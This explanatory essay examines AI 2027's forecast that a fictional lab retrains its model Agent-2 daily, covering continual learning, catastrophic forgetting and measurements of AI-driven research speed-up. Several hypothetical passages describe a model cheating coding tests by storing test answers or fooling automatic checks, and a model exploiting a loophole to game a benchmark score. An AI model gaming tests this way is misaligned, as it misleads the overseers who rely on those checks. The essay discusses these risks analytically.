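# AI 2027's forecast for January 2027: Agent-2, the model that never finishes training

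## What the scenario says will happen in January 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published online on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which artificial intelligence goes from the clumsy assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work and wrote it with forecaster Eli Lifland, AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, computer science student Romeo Dean and blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invented a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and the story follows its successive models, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

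In AI 2027's forecast for January 2027, OpenBrain retrains its newest model, Agent-2, every day, so training never really ends. Agent-2's help triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, which is improvement from better methods rather than more computing power. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 to the public, officially because of its dangers.

### How sure the authors were

Several newspapers, misled by the title, reported 2027 as a confident date. It was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, and their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything, as 2028, and Lifland's as 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*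 gives medians from 2028 to 2033 for the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

Part of the gap comes from the timing of the first draft. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the draft dated from early 2024, when the story's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median. The median then moved later, and shifting the whole plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. Lifland also said that the authors wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew to be individually unlikely. Nearly continuous training is probably closer to a big question, since so much of the later plot depends on it, while a new version every day looks more like one of the details.

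AI 2027 ends its account of 2026 with a warning that events become much less predictable from January 2027. Its forecast up to that point mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From then on, it assumes that AI is speeding up AI research enough for progress to outpace those trends. In the scenario, OpenBrain's models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks during 2027. AI 2027 describes a pace up to five times slower or faster as plausible, which means this could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

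Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But by November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers would arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

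### What training does to a model

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect one enormous formula. The numbers in the formula, called weights, determine what text the model produces from the text it is given, and training adjusts them. Agent-2's weights fill a file of about three terabytes.

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across roughly an internet's worth of writing. Early on, it learns simple patterns, such as that "you" follows "Pleased to meet". Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions and completes tasks. In one common technique, developers give the model a description of a helpful, honest chatbot, collect its replies, and train it on those replies without the description. Afterwards the model behaves as if the description were always there, because training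 has built the description's effect into the weights.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that matters most for January 2027. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. RL needs a way to score attempts, but nobody has to write out a correct solution.

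Labs usually finish training a model before they deploy it, and its weights then stay fixed. If a user corrects the model on Monday, its weights are the same on Tuesday. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never stops training Agent-2.

### What goes into Agent-2

By January 2027, OpenBrain has finished pretraining Agent-2 and is post-training it with Agent-1's help. Much of the training data is synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote it. OpenBrain produces this data in bulk, then evaluates and filters it before training Agent-2 on it. "AI 2027" gives rejection sampling as an example of the filtering and cites DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 as models whose developers had already used the technique.

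In rejection sampling, a model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times and is then trained only on the attempts that pass the check. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. The attempts that pass are better than the model's typical work, even though the model produced all of them, so training on them improves its typical work. The new information comes from the check, and without a good one, training a model on its own output mostly reinforces what it already does.

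*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading company will use about 20% of its computing power in 2027 to make synthetic data. In the scenario, by March, three huge datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are producing this data and two more are updating the weights.

By the same formula, rejection sampling breaks down when a model rarely succeeds. If it finishes a week-long project one time in 100,000, then 64 tries will nearly always yield nothing to train on. Lifland told AXRP that when they began writing, Kokotajlo's intuition was that models were already very good at most things other than long chains of action, and mainly needed training on those. In the scenario, Agent-1 still can't beat an unfamiliar video game a year before Agent-2.

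So OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks, which gives the model complete examples to imitate. The footnote with the price reads like the back of an envelope:

20,000 full-time workers × $100 an hour × 2,000 hours a year = $4 billion a year

That comes to 40 million hours of recorded work. If the typical task took a working week, that would be a million recordings a year, or a little under 3,000 a day. The spending is large for a data budget but modest next to OpenBrain's computing costs for 2026, which AI 2027 puts at $40 billion.

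In addition to training on the synthetic data and the recordings, Agent-2 undergoes RL almost continuously on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. The research tasks are still fairly modest. In a typical one, the model gets some chips and instructions for an experiment, and is scored as a machine-learning engineer would be. Unlike rejection sampling, RL also uses failed attempts, which push the weights away from whatever went wrong.

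### Two days of the loop

Each day, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights using data that the previous day's version generated. AI 2027 describes the model as "built to never really finish training".

The task and numbers in this example are invented. One coding challenge is to make a slow data-processing program run twice as fast without changing its output. On Monday, that day's version of Agent-2 makes 200 attempts. Automatic tests time each new program and compare its output with the original's, and six attempts pass. Another copy of the model inspects the six and rejects one because it got its speed by storing the test answers in advance. Each of the remaining five is a full record of what the model read, tried, broke and repaired.

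By Tuesday morning OpenBrain has trained Agent-2 on those five records, along with the successes from many thousands of other tasks. RL has made the habits behind Monday's failures a little rarer, and useful steps, like measuring where the time goes before rewriting anything, more likely. Tuesday's Agent-2 passes the same challenge 15 times out of 200. It also succeeds once at a harder version, which requires a program four times as fast and which Monday's model failed on every try. That success goes into the training for Wednesday's model.

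The example requires an automatic test, plenty of computing power, and a supply of tasks that the model often fails but occasionally passes. It doesn't require a new learning algorithm. It also relies on the five records being good. If the inspecting copy had missed the cheat, Tuesday's model would have become slightly more inclined to cheat.

Because the loop depends on tests, it should improve some skills faster than others. Games and code come with scores, but the quality of a research idea can't be scored, or at least not for months. AI 2027 gives this as the reason OpenBrain is still struggling well into the spring to train "research taste" (skill at choosing what to study and which experiments to run). The scenario therefore implies that daily retraining in January should improve Agent-2's engineering faster than its research.

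### From Agent-1 to Agent-3

Training also drags on for Agent-1, an earlier OpenBrain model. In its account of late 2025, AI 2027 already calls "finishes training" a misnomer for Agent-1, because OpenBrain keeps issuing "frequently updated" versions. In the examples it gives, the updates fix gaps that somebody has noticed. Agent-1 is weaker in obscure programming languages than in Python, so OpenBrain generates training data in those languages. It also needs to fit into office life, so OpenBrain builds a curriculum to teach it the messaging program Slack. Agent-2's updates no longer wait for somebody to notice a gap. AI 2027 presents this as a difference of degree, writing that Agent-2 fits the description "more so than previous models".

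Agent-3 brings new methods in March 2027. One lets the model carry its reasoning and long-term memory as long lists of numbers, which can hold far more than written text. Another is iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain uses a lot of compute to get an unusually good answer out of the model, by letting it think for longer or running many copies side by side, and then trains the model to reach the same answer with much less compute. It then repeats the process with the improved model. Rejection sampling is already a crude form of this, and AI 2027 says that early versions had worked for years on mathematics and code. The March version is more efficient and works on more kinds of tasks, because the models have become good enough judges to score work that has no answer key.

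Training continues in this direction for the rest of 2027, from an early and rather brute-force stage in January. In June, OpenBrain decides against starting giant new training runs and puts the computing power into near-continuous RL on its existing model. By September, Agent-4 learns more from each piece of training data.

### Three meanings of continual learning

AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as effectively "online learning" (the quotation marks are in the original). Strictly, an online learner updates after each new example, whereas Agent-2 updates once a day on a large batch. The looser term "continual learning" is more confusing, because people use it for at least three different things.

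In AI 2027's account of January 2027, OpenBrain retrains one master set of weights every day and runs all its copies of Agent-2 from the result. If a copy spends an afternoon on a bug, that work changes the weights only if a record of it is included in the next training batch.

**Retraining on data from real use** uses the same training process but adds records of the model's work for people to the games and set exercises. The January text doesn't mention this. Since OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public, the data would have to come largely from its own staff, each of whom now manages a team of AIs.

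**On-the-job learning** by a single AI is much more demanding. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that its absence was the main thing keeping language models from replacing office workers. Patel expects that after six months, an AI video editor should understand the channel, its audience and its owner's preferences as deeply as a human editor would. Patel compared working with current models to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt before the next takes over with written notes about what went wrong. Patel doubted that RL would solve this, because nobody builds a special training environment for every small part of an editor's job.

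These distinctions are less sharp than they sound. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people on the job may already be doing something close to RL when they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. On this view, AI lags in two measurable respects, how reliably it can judge its own work and how much it learns from each experience, and both were improving. If Greenblatt is right, ordinary retraining could, with enough progress, gradually become what Patel wants, though that would still be far from a nightly batch of coding challenges.

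Kokotajlo clarified which meaning the scenario intends in a comment under Patel's essay, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Kokotajlo wrote that the scenario shows a gradual transition and described its middle stages: "Every week, and then eventually every day, they stack on another fine-tuning run". (Fine-tuning is further training on a model that already works.) Kokotajlo expected retraining on real use to come in gradually, as real work made up a growing share of the added data. The comment called the result a "janky unprincipled solution in early 2027", with more elegant and effective methods to follow around the middle of the year.

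The January 2027 forecast is more modest than the heading "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning" suggests. Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed about when AI will learn on the job as people do, but their even-odds dates, the end of 2028 and 2032, are both later than January 2027. A leading lab still training its models in separate runs months apart, with no further training in between, would be evidence against the January forecast, but an AI that still forgets its user's preferences overnight would not.

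## Can a model be retrained every day and keep improving?

As far as outsiders can see, companies still release their leading models as separate, numbered products. Two write-ups of one benchmark by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, happen to show the pace. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, covers Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By October, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* had added Opus 5, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. That is a new model every month or two from each company, which is fast but still far slower than daily.

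Version numbers reveal little about what happens to the weights between releases. In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo counted AI 2027's line about "finishes training" being a misnomer as correct, because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all continuations of one base model. That is a common guess among outsiders, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. One reader gave the prediction only a B or B-minus, objecting that the scenario never defined "frequently" and that people still seemed to be waiting for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.0 to finish training before it could be released. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog that the scenario places continual learning in early 2027, so nobody should have expected it by the end of 2025. That's fair, but it also means that a good grade for 2025 is weak evidence about January 2027.

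Some commercial products already update faster than the forecast requires. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, with RL on live use, rewarding suggestions that programmers accept. In September 2025 the company reported that it could release a new version and collect the data for the next one in 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor has since used online RL on Composer, its coding agent. xAI has announced weekly updates for Grok 4.2.

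So the engineering of frequent updates is manageable. But autocomplete is about the easiest case, because each suggestion takes a fraction of a second to produce and the programmer accepts or rejects it moments later. Agent-2's tasks take much longer, and often nobody is there to judge the results.

### What could break the loop

All of a network's skills share the same weights, so training on something new can overwrite something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, that it persists in large language models, and that there is some evidence that bigger models forget more.

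Small losses add up when a model is updated every day. Suppose, hypothetically, that each update removes 1% of the model's remaining skill at something missing from that day's batch, such as translating Latin. A routine test could easily miss a 1% drop, but after January's 31 updates the model would have lost about 27% of the skill.

The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old material into each new batch. A lab can continue from the existing weights and add a sample of the old data, as one Transformer reader commented. Transformer therefore overstates the computing required when it describes an update as retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material. Another remedy, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which works for minor changes but not for large new skills. OpenBrain has the old data and plenty of computing power, so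 forgetting seems more likely to make the retraining loop less efficient than to stop it.

People who study continual learning often sound more pessimistic than that, partly because they have a harder goal in mind. Google's Nested Learning is a much-praised design in which some weights change quickly while others hold steady. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's researchers were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's test models were also tiny, with at most 1.3 billion weights. Liu thinks a real solution would gather its own training data from whatever it experiences and work out for itself which problem it was facing. OpenBrain's staff and Agent-1 do those things for Agent-2, so forgetting a little less might be enough to make its daily retraining work.

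A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on a long series of small image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear model achieves. It's hard to know how 2,000 small tasks compare with a month of updates to a three-terabyte language model. A lab that noticed the problem could also retrain from an older copy of the weights, but that would interrupt the model's continuous training.

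The bigger danger for a model that learns from its own output is probably bad data. In a hypothetical case, Agent-2 makes 10,000 attempts at a hard coding challenge. Ten solve it honestly, and 100 cheat in a way that fools the automatic tests. Another copy of the model inspects all 110 and catches 80% of the cheats. The remaining 30 go into the next day's training, and 20 of them are cheats. On easy challenges, where honest solutions are common, the same error rate would do little harm. The problem is worst at the edge of the model's ability, which is where the loop is supposed to produce its gains.

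Training can also make a model worse at checking its own work. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Greenblatt named "robust self-verification" as something current AIs are weak at. "Robust" means that the model's judgement of its own work has to stay accurate while training pushes the model to exploit any mistake in it.

A model can also game a score without clearly cheating. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts at Epoch AI's board game benchmark by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The rules allowed this, and the best human player in the test had used the same card. But the card let players skip much of the planning that Epoch AI wanted to measure, so Epoch AI banned it. No training was involved, but if a lab had been training on those scores, the next day's model would have relied on the card even more and practised the rest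 of the game even less.

Practice may also fail to carry over to other tasks. *EconoTimes' AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games (2026)* describes an experiment in which language models rewrote agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. The rewritten harnesses did better on the games used to develop them, but on games held back for testing, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4, so the true effect could be zero. The experiment changed the harnesses, not the models' weights, but training Agent-2 on a collection of games and coding challenges carries the same risk.

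### Will long tasks run short?

One objection to AI 2027 is that training data for long tasks barely exists. A six-month software project involves at least a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a typical training example has a few thousand. The argument is that a model needs the whole working record, including the failed experiments and colleagues' comments, and not just the finished code. Hardly any such records are public, and models can't write convincing ones because they can't yet do long projects. Labs would therefore have to pay people to produce the records and wait for them, which could delay a superhuman coder by years or even decades.

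AI 2027 has OpenBrain pay people to record projects. Its 20,000 workers could record 40,000 six-month projects in a year, but the first would be ready only after six months. Nobody making the argument has established how many examples a model needs, so it is unclear whether 40,000 would be enough.

The best reply comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was answering a similar worry about teaching an AI to do someone's taxes. He pointed out that the job breaks into smaller pieces that a person or another AI can check separately. People, too, rarely work for hours on something that nobody can verify. If that's right, a lab can use RL on the pieces and doesn't need recordings of experts. This seems convincing for most programming, but less so for projects where the hard part is deciding what the pieces should be. In January, though, Agent-2 is mostly learning engineering, and the shortage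 would matter more in March, when the scenario depends on a superhuman coder.

A related problem does affect a daily schedule. Patel noted in the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay that if a task takes two hours, the AI has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Running thousands of copies side by side gives more attempts, but none of them finishes sooner. An attempt that takes three days can't contribute to the same day's update, and by the time it ends, the version that began it is three versions out of date. Labs can train on slightly outdated attempts, and AIs often finish in hours what takes a person a week, but daily updates still favour tasks that fit inside a day.

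### What the tests of learning measure

Epoch AI built its benchmark EBR-bench to test directly whether models learn from experience. A model repeatedly plays the opening of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure wilderness card game. It can keep notes, and only the last few playthroughs count towards its score. A person takes two to four hours to finish a playthrough and can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

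At launch in July 2026, Epoch AI found no improvement across 30 playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 objectives. The models kept making the same mistakes. The game's "fatigue" strips cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so they lost about half the expert's playing time. They also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. An experienced player's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

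That result went out of date quickly. Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing a model's best score after eight practice playthroughs with its score without practice. Around the end of July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. The best models now beat the median human on average and occasionally match the top human, though the human group was small, with 13 people finishing. There may still be a low limit on how much AI improves with practice. Epoch AI dropped its runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra ones added little.

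An outside audit by Generality Labs found that the models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes when they needed strategy. The auditors thought Epoch AI's set-up held the models back. Epoch AI accepted that it probably wasn't measuring the upper limit of their ability, but declined to force the models to tidy their notes, since keeping good notes is part of the skill.

Other results also suggest that models now figure things out faster. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to execute a solution in the benchmark's interactive environments. But the field still lacks good tests. When Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) introduced their own in *Continual Learning Bench* in June, they wrote that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed.

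None of this tests daily retraining, because EBR-bench keeps the weights fixed and the model can retain what it learns only in its notes or in summaries of its earlier play. Daily retraining would change the weights. A lab could add Earthborne Rangers to its training tasks and have a better player within days, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that focused training would help. That model might still be very bad at learning another obscure game from its notes.

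A proper test would give the same unfamiliar tasks to successive snapshots of one model, such as those saved every Monday for two months. Outsiders can't run that test on a model that a lab keeps private.

### Does Patel's objection reach January?

Patel forecasts human-like on-the-job learning for 2032 and Kokotajlo for 2028, largely because they disagree about how much AI will accelerate research. Kokotajlo expects algorithmic progress to speed up once AI can do all of a lab's coding, and again as AI takes over the rest of the research. In the comments at the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo wrote that inventions that feel like they belong in 2032 would then arrive within the same year. Someone who doubts this acceleration has little reason to prefer 2028.

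Patel and Kokotajlo hardly disagree about January 2027. Patel expects labs to ship "a broken early version of continual learning" well before anything that learns like a person, and Kokotajlo's janky stack of fine-tuning runs would fit that description fairly well. Patel's objection does limit the range of skills that daily updates can improve. If every skill needs its own purpose-built training environment, Agent-2's gains will stay concentrated in engineering. That is compatible with AI 2027's forecast for January, but not with its forecast for the middle of the year, when OpenBrain's models are supposed to be doing most of the research.

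Greenblatt thinks even this may not be much of an obstacle. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of learning uses perhaps 3 × 10²³ computing operations. AI training runs were heading for 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. Labs can therefore make up for inefficient learning with more computation, and they can also share whatever one model learns among all its copies. In the Dwarkesh Podcast discussion, Greenblatt guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it learned on the job as efficiently as the best people do. If so, Patel could be right about 2032 but wrong that on-the-job learning has to come first.

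Others doubt that the weights need to change. Mowshowitz wrote in February 2026 that continual learning would mostly come from giving models the right text to read, including saved instructions for particular jobs, and that this would be "plenty good enough". Anyone who trains lessons into a model's weights has to start again when a better model comes out a few months later, whereas notes carry over to the new model. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reached a similar view that month after using Claude Opus 4.6. Before starting a project, the model would look through Ball's earlier ones and recall, for instance, that a certain dataset had needed an unusual preparation step.

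Notes lose information. Patel complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session had dropped the reason for it. thezvi suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment, as human programmers do. One alternative is to keep the whole history in the model's context instead of summarizing it. A commenter at the Dwarkesh Podcast who works on this approach estimated that a software engineer's career would amount to about a million times more text than a million-token model can hold. Existing models also stopped benefiting after the first few examples. The commenter thought better designs could fix this, but had spent almost three years on the problem without solving it.

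If Mowshowitz and Ball are right, AI 2027's January forecast could be wrong about daily training without much changing in the rest of the story. A lab's AIs might still get steadily better at its work by sharing code, notes and instructions, with no overnight training run.

Expert forecasts offer little guidance. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. Under four weeks of the year remain, and it would be a stretch to call five extra objectives in a card game a satisfying solution. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that fixing this and the other flaws of AI agents would take about a decade. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants entirely different methods, in which a system learns continually from its own experience.

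In a small survey of AI safety researchers in 2026, five of the seven who answered put the chance that AI agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years below 50%. The survey's organisers called it low-effort, and answers to each forecasting question were spread over 70 percentage points. Widespread use would also require much more than one lab retraining one model for its own staff. One respondent who put the chance at 40% would have said 65% for working prototypes that were still too costly, unreliable or insecure to deploy widely, which is closer to what Agent-2 would be.

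## Would Agent-2 triple the pace of algorithmic progress?

OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day mainly so the model can speed up the company's own research. The AI Futures Project measures this speed-up with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it. Those weeks include the time experiments take to run, so a lab whose programmers work ten times faster could still have a multiplier of only 2.

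The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. It rises to 2 with the latest version of Agent-1, 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027 and 4 with Agent-3 in March. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, because the AI Futures Project credits algorithms with only about half of it. More computing power supplies the rest, and Agent-2 doesn't make chips arrive any sooner. Tripling one half and leaving the other alone doubles the total:

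0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

| Model in the scenario | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| Agent-1, latest version | 2x | 1.5x |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3x | 2x |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4x | 2.5x |

A real lab that AI had made twice as fast overall would therefore have caught up with Agent-2.

### Where the 3x comes from

Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, which means designing and running experiments. Its research taste, or skill at deciding what to try, is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists, so people still choose the direction of the research.

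*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, derives a multiplier for the superhuman coder that arrives in March but doesn't separately derive Agent-2's 3x, which must be lower. It starts from the premise that a superhuman coder would make the coding in a research project about 100 times faster, after which everything else becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose a research project takes 12 days, with six spent writing code, four running experiments and two interpreting the results. Even instant coding would only double the pace. To triple it, the AI would have to save time elsewhere too. If coding took 0.6 days, the AI saved two days of computing by catching bugs that would have ruined half the runs, and clearer results cut interpretation to 1.4 days, the project would take four days.

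Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate several savings of this kind. Switching chips quickly to whichever team is ready for them might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments and wasting less computing power might each add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and testing more things per experiment might add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They also apply a penalty of up to 20% because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Multiplying the middles of these ranges gives about 5.8, and they settle on 5, a little above the scenario's figure of 4 for Agent-3.

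They say this is a guess. There is also reason to suspect it's too high, because when they extended the method to an AI that matches the best human researchers, it gave a multiplier of 417. They didn't believe that figure and used 25 instead, based mostly on surveys.

The surveys are small. In one, six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 40% for leading labs, whose research needs more computing. From this they estimate that if everyone at a lab worked 30 times faster on the same chips, research would go only about seven times faster. (Their formula actually gives nearly eight, but six people's guesses can't support that kind of precision.)

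Eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered another survey. Their median estimate was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only its median researchers, and that research taste alone would account for a factor of 3.25. Better taste could therefore get a lab past the bottleneck by making each experiment more useful. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect even the superhuman coder to have taste at only the 25th percentile, so the 3x for January has to come mostly from engineering.

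### Why the speed-up looked late

For most of 2026, the speed-up from AI was one of the scenario's weaker predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Benchmark scores and datacentre construction raised that average, but they estimated the speed-up itself at only 17% of what they had predicted. By August, their estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

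The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier forecast did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

Much of the argument was about coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers code with AI. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use early 2025 models, yet believed that AI had saved them time, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Newer models probably do save time, but the trial stopped being a good way to measure how much. When METR (2026) repeated it, developers held back some of the tasks on which they most wanted AI's help, and many of the keenest users probably didn't take part, so the result was likely an underestimate.

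Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. On LessWrong, *wunan's Shortform* quoted an early one in which heavy users of the company's models reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. A later survey gave 4x, but Kokotajlo's estimate was 2x. METR (2026) thought such surveys provided little evidence, because the samples were small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging their own speed.

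The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that researchers were therefore getting more than twice as much done, provided that each line was worth as much as before. That is a big assumption, since AI makes it very easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

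### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had invited METR to look at its internal data and interview its staff. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it free use of their models.

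Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They also looked at benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how much the company used AI.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "about twice as fast" on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

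METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check this estimate least, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it added that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

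Lifland and colleagues combined the two figures into an AI-driven pace of 1.7x. The sum is roughly as follows. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, the multiplier *m* for algorithms alone comes from

0.5 × *m* + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7

which gives *m* = 2.4. That puts Anthropic between the latest Agent-1 and Agent-2, two or three months before Agent-2 is due. The ends of METR's confidence interval correspond to multipliers of 1.8 and 3.9, so Anthropic may have been a little short of the latest Agent-1 or already nearly level with Agent-3.

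Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, draws a bolder conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress and estimates that algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for doubts about AI's share. Cotra estimates that the researchers themselves must then be around 10x faster. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of progress takes nine times the labour, and the easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed. Anthropic's staff were by then reporting about 12x.

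Cotra's comparison is to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way.

### Is reality five months ahead?

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, but the half-and-half rule gives a smaller lead. In the scenario, overall progress rises from 1.5x to 2x when Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, so a real 1.7x in November 2026 would be about two months early. A five-month lead would match the scenario's April 2027, when Agent-3 has already raised the overall pace to 2.5x.

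One way to get five months is to compare averages. METR's 1.9x is a growth rate over the whole year since October 2025, whereas the scenario's multipliers describe particular moments. If the multiplier rises steadily through 2026, the scenario's overall pace averages about 1.7x over the twelve months to April 2027. The authors probably calculated it differently, though, since they treat 1.7x as the pace in November itself. On that reading, two months seems the better answer.

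Either way, the speed-up was a surprise. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the authors' model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of one that large by November. Kokotajlo had also put only even odds on an AI that outdoes the best human researchers arriving before 2029. All the authors now expect such an AI in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

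Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

### Reasons to think the number is too high

The simplest objection comes from METR's own figures, which show a speed-up of 1.4x when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have scored lower than they deserved, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If 1.4x is right and AI's share is still 80%, the algorithmic multiplier is only about 1.6, barely above the scenario's figure for early 2026.

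Anthropic's scores may also have jumped once and then carried on much as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support this, with a single step up at Claude Mythos, the first of a larger class of model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The single-jump explanation is harder to defend when unreleased models are included, because their scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos.

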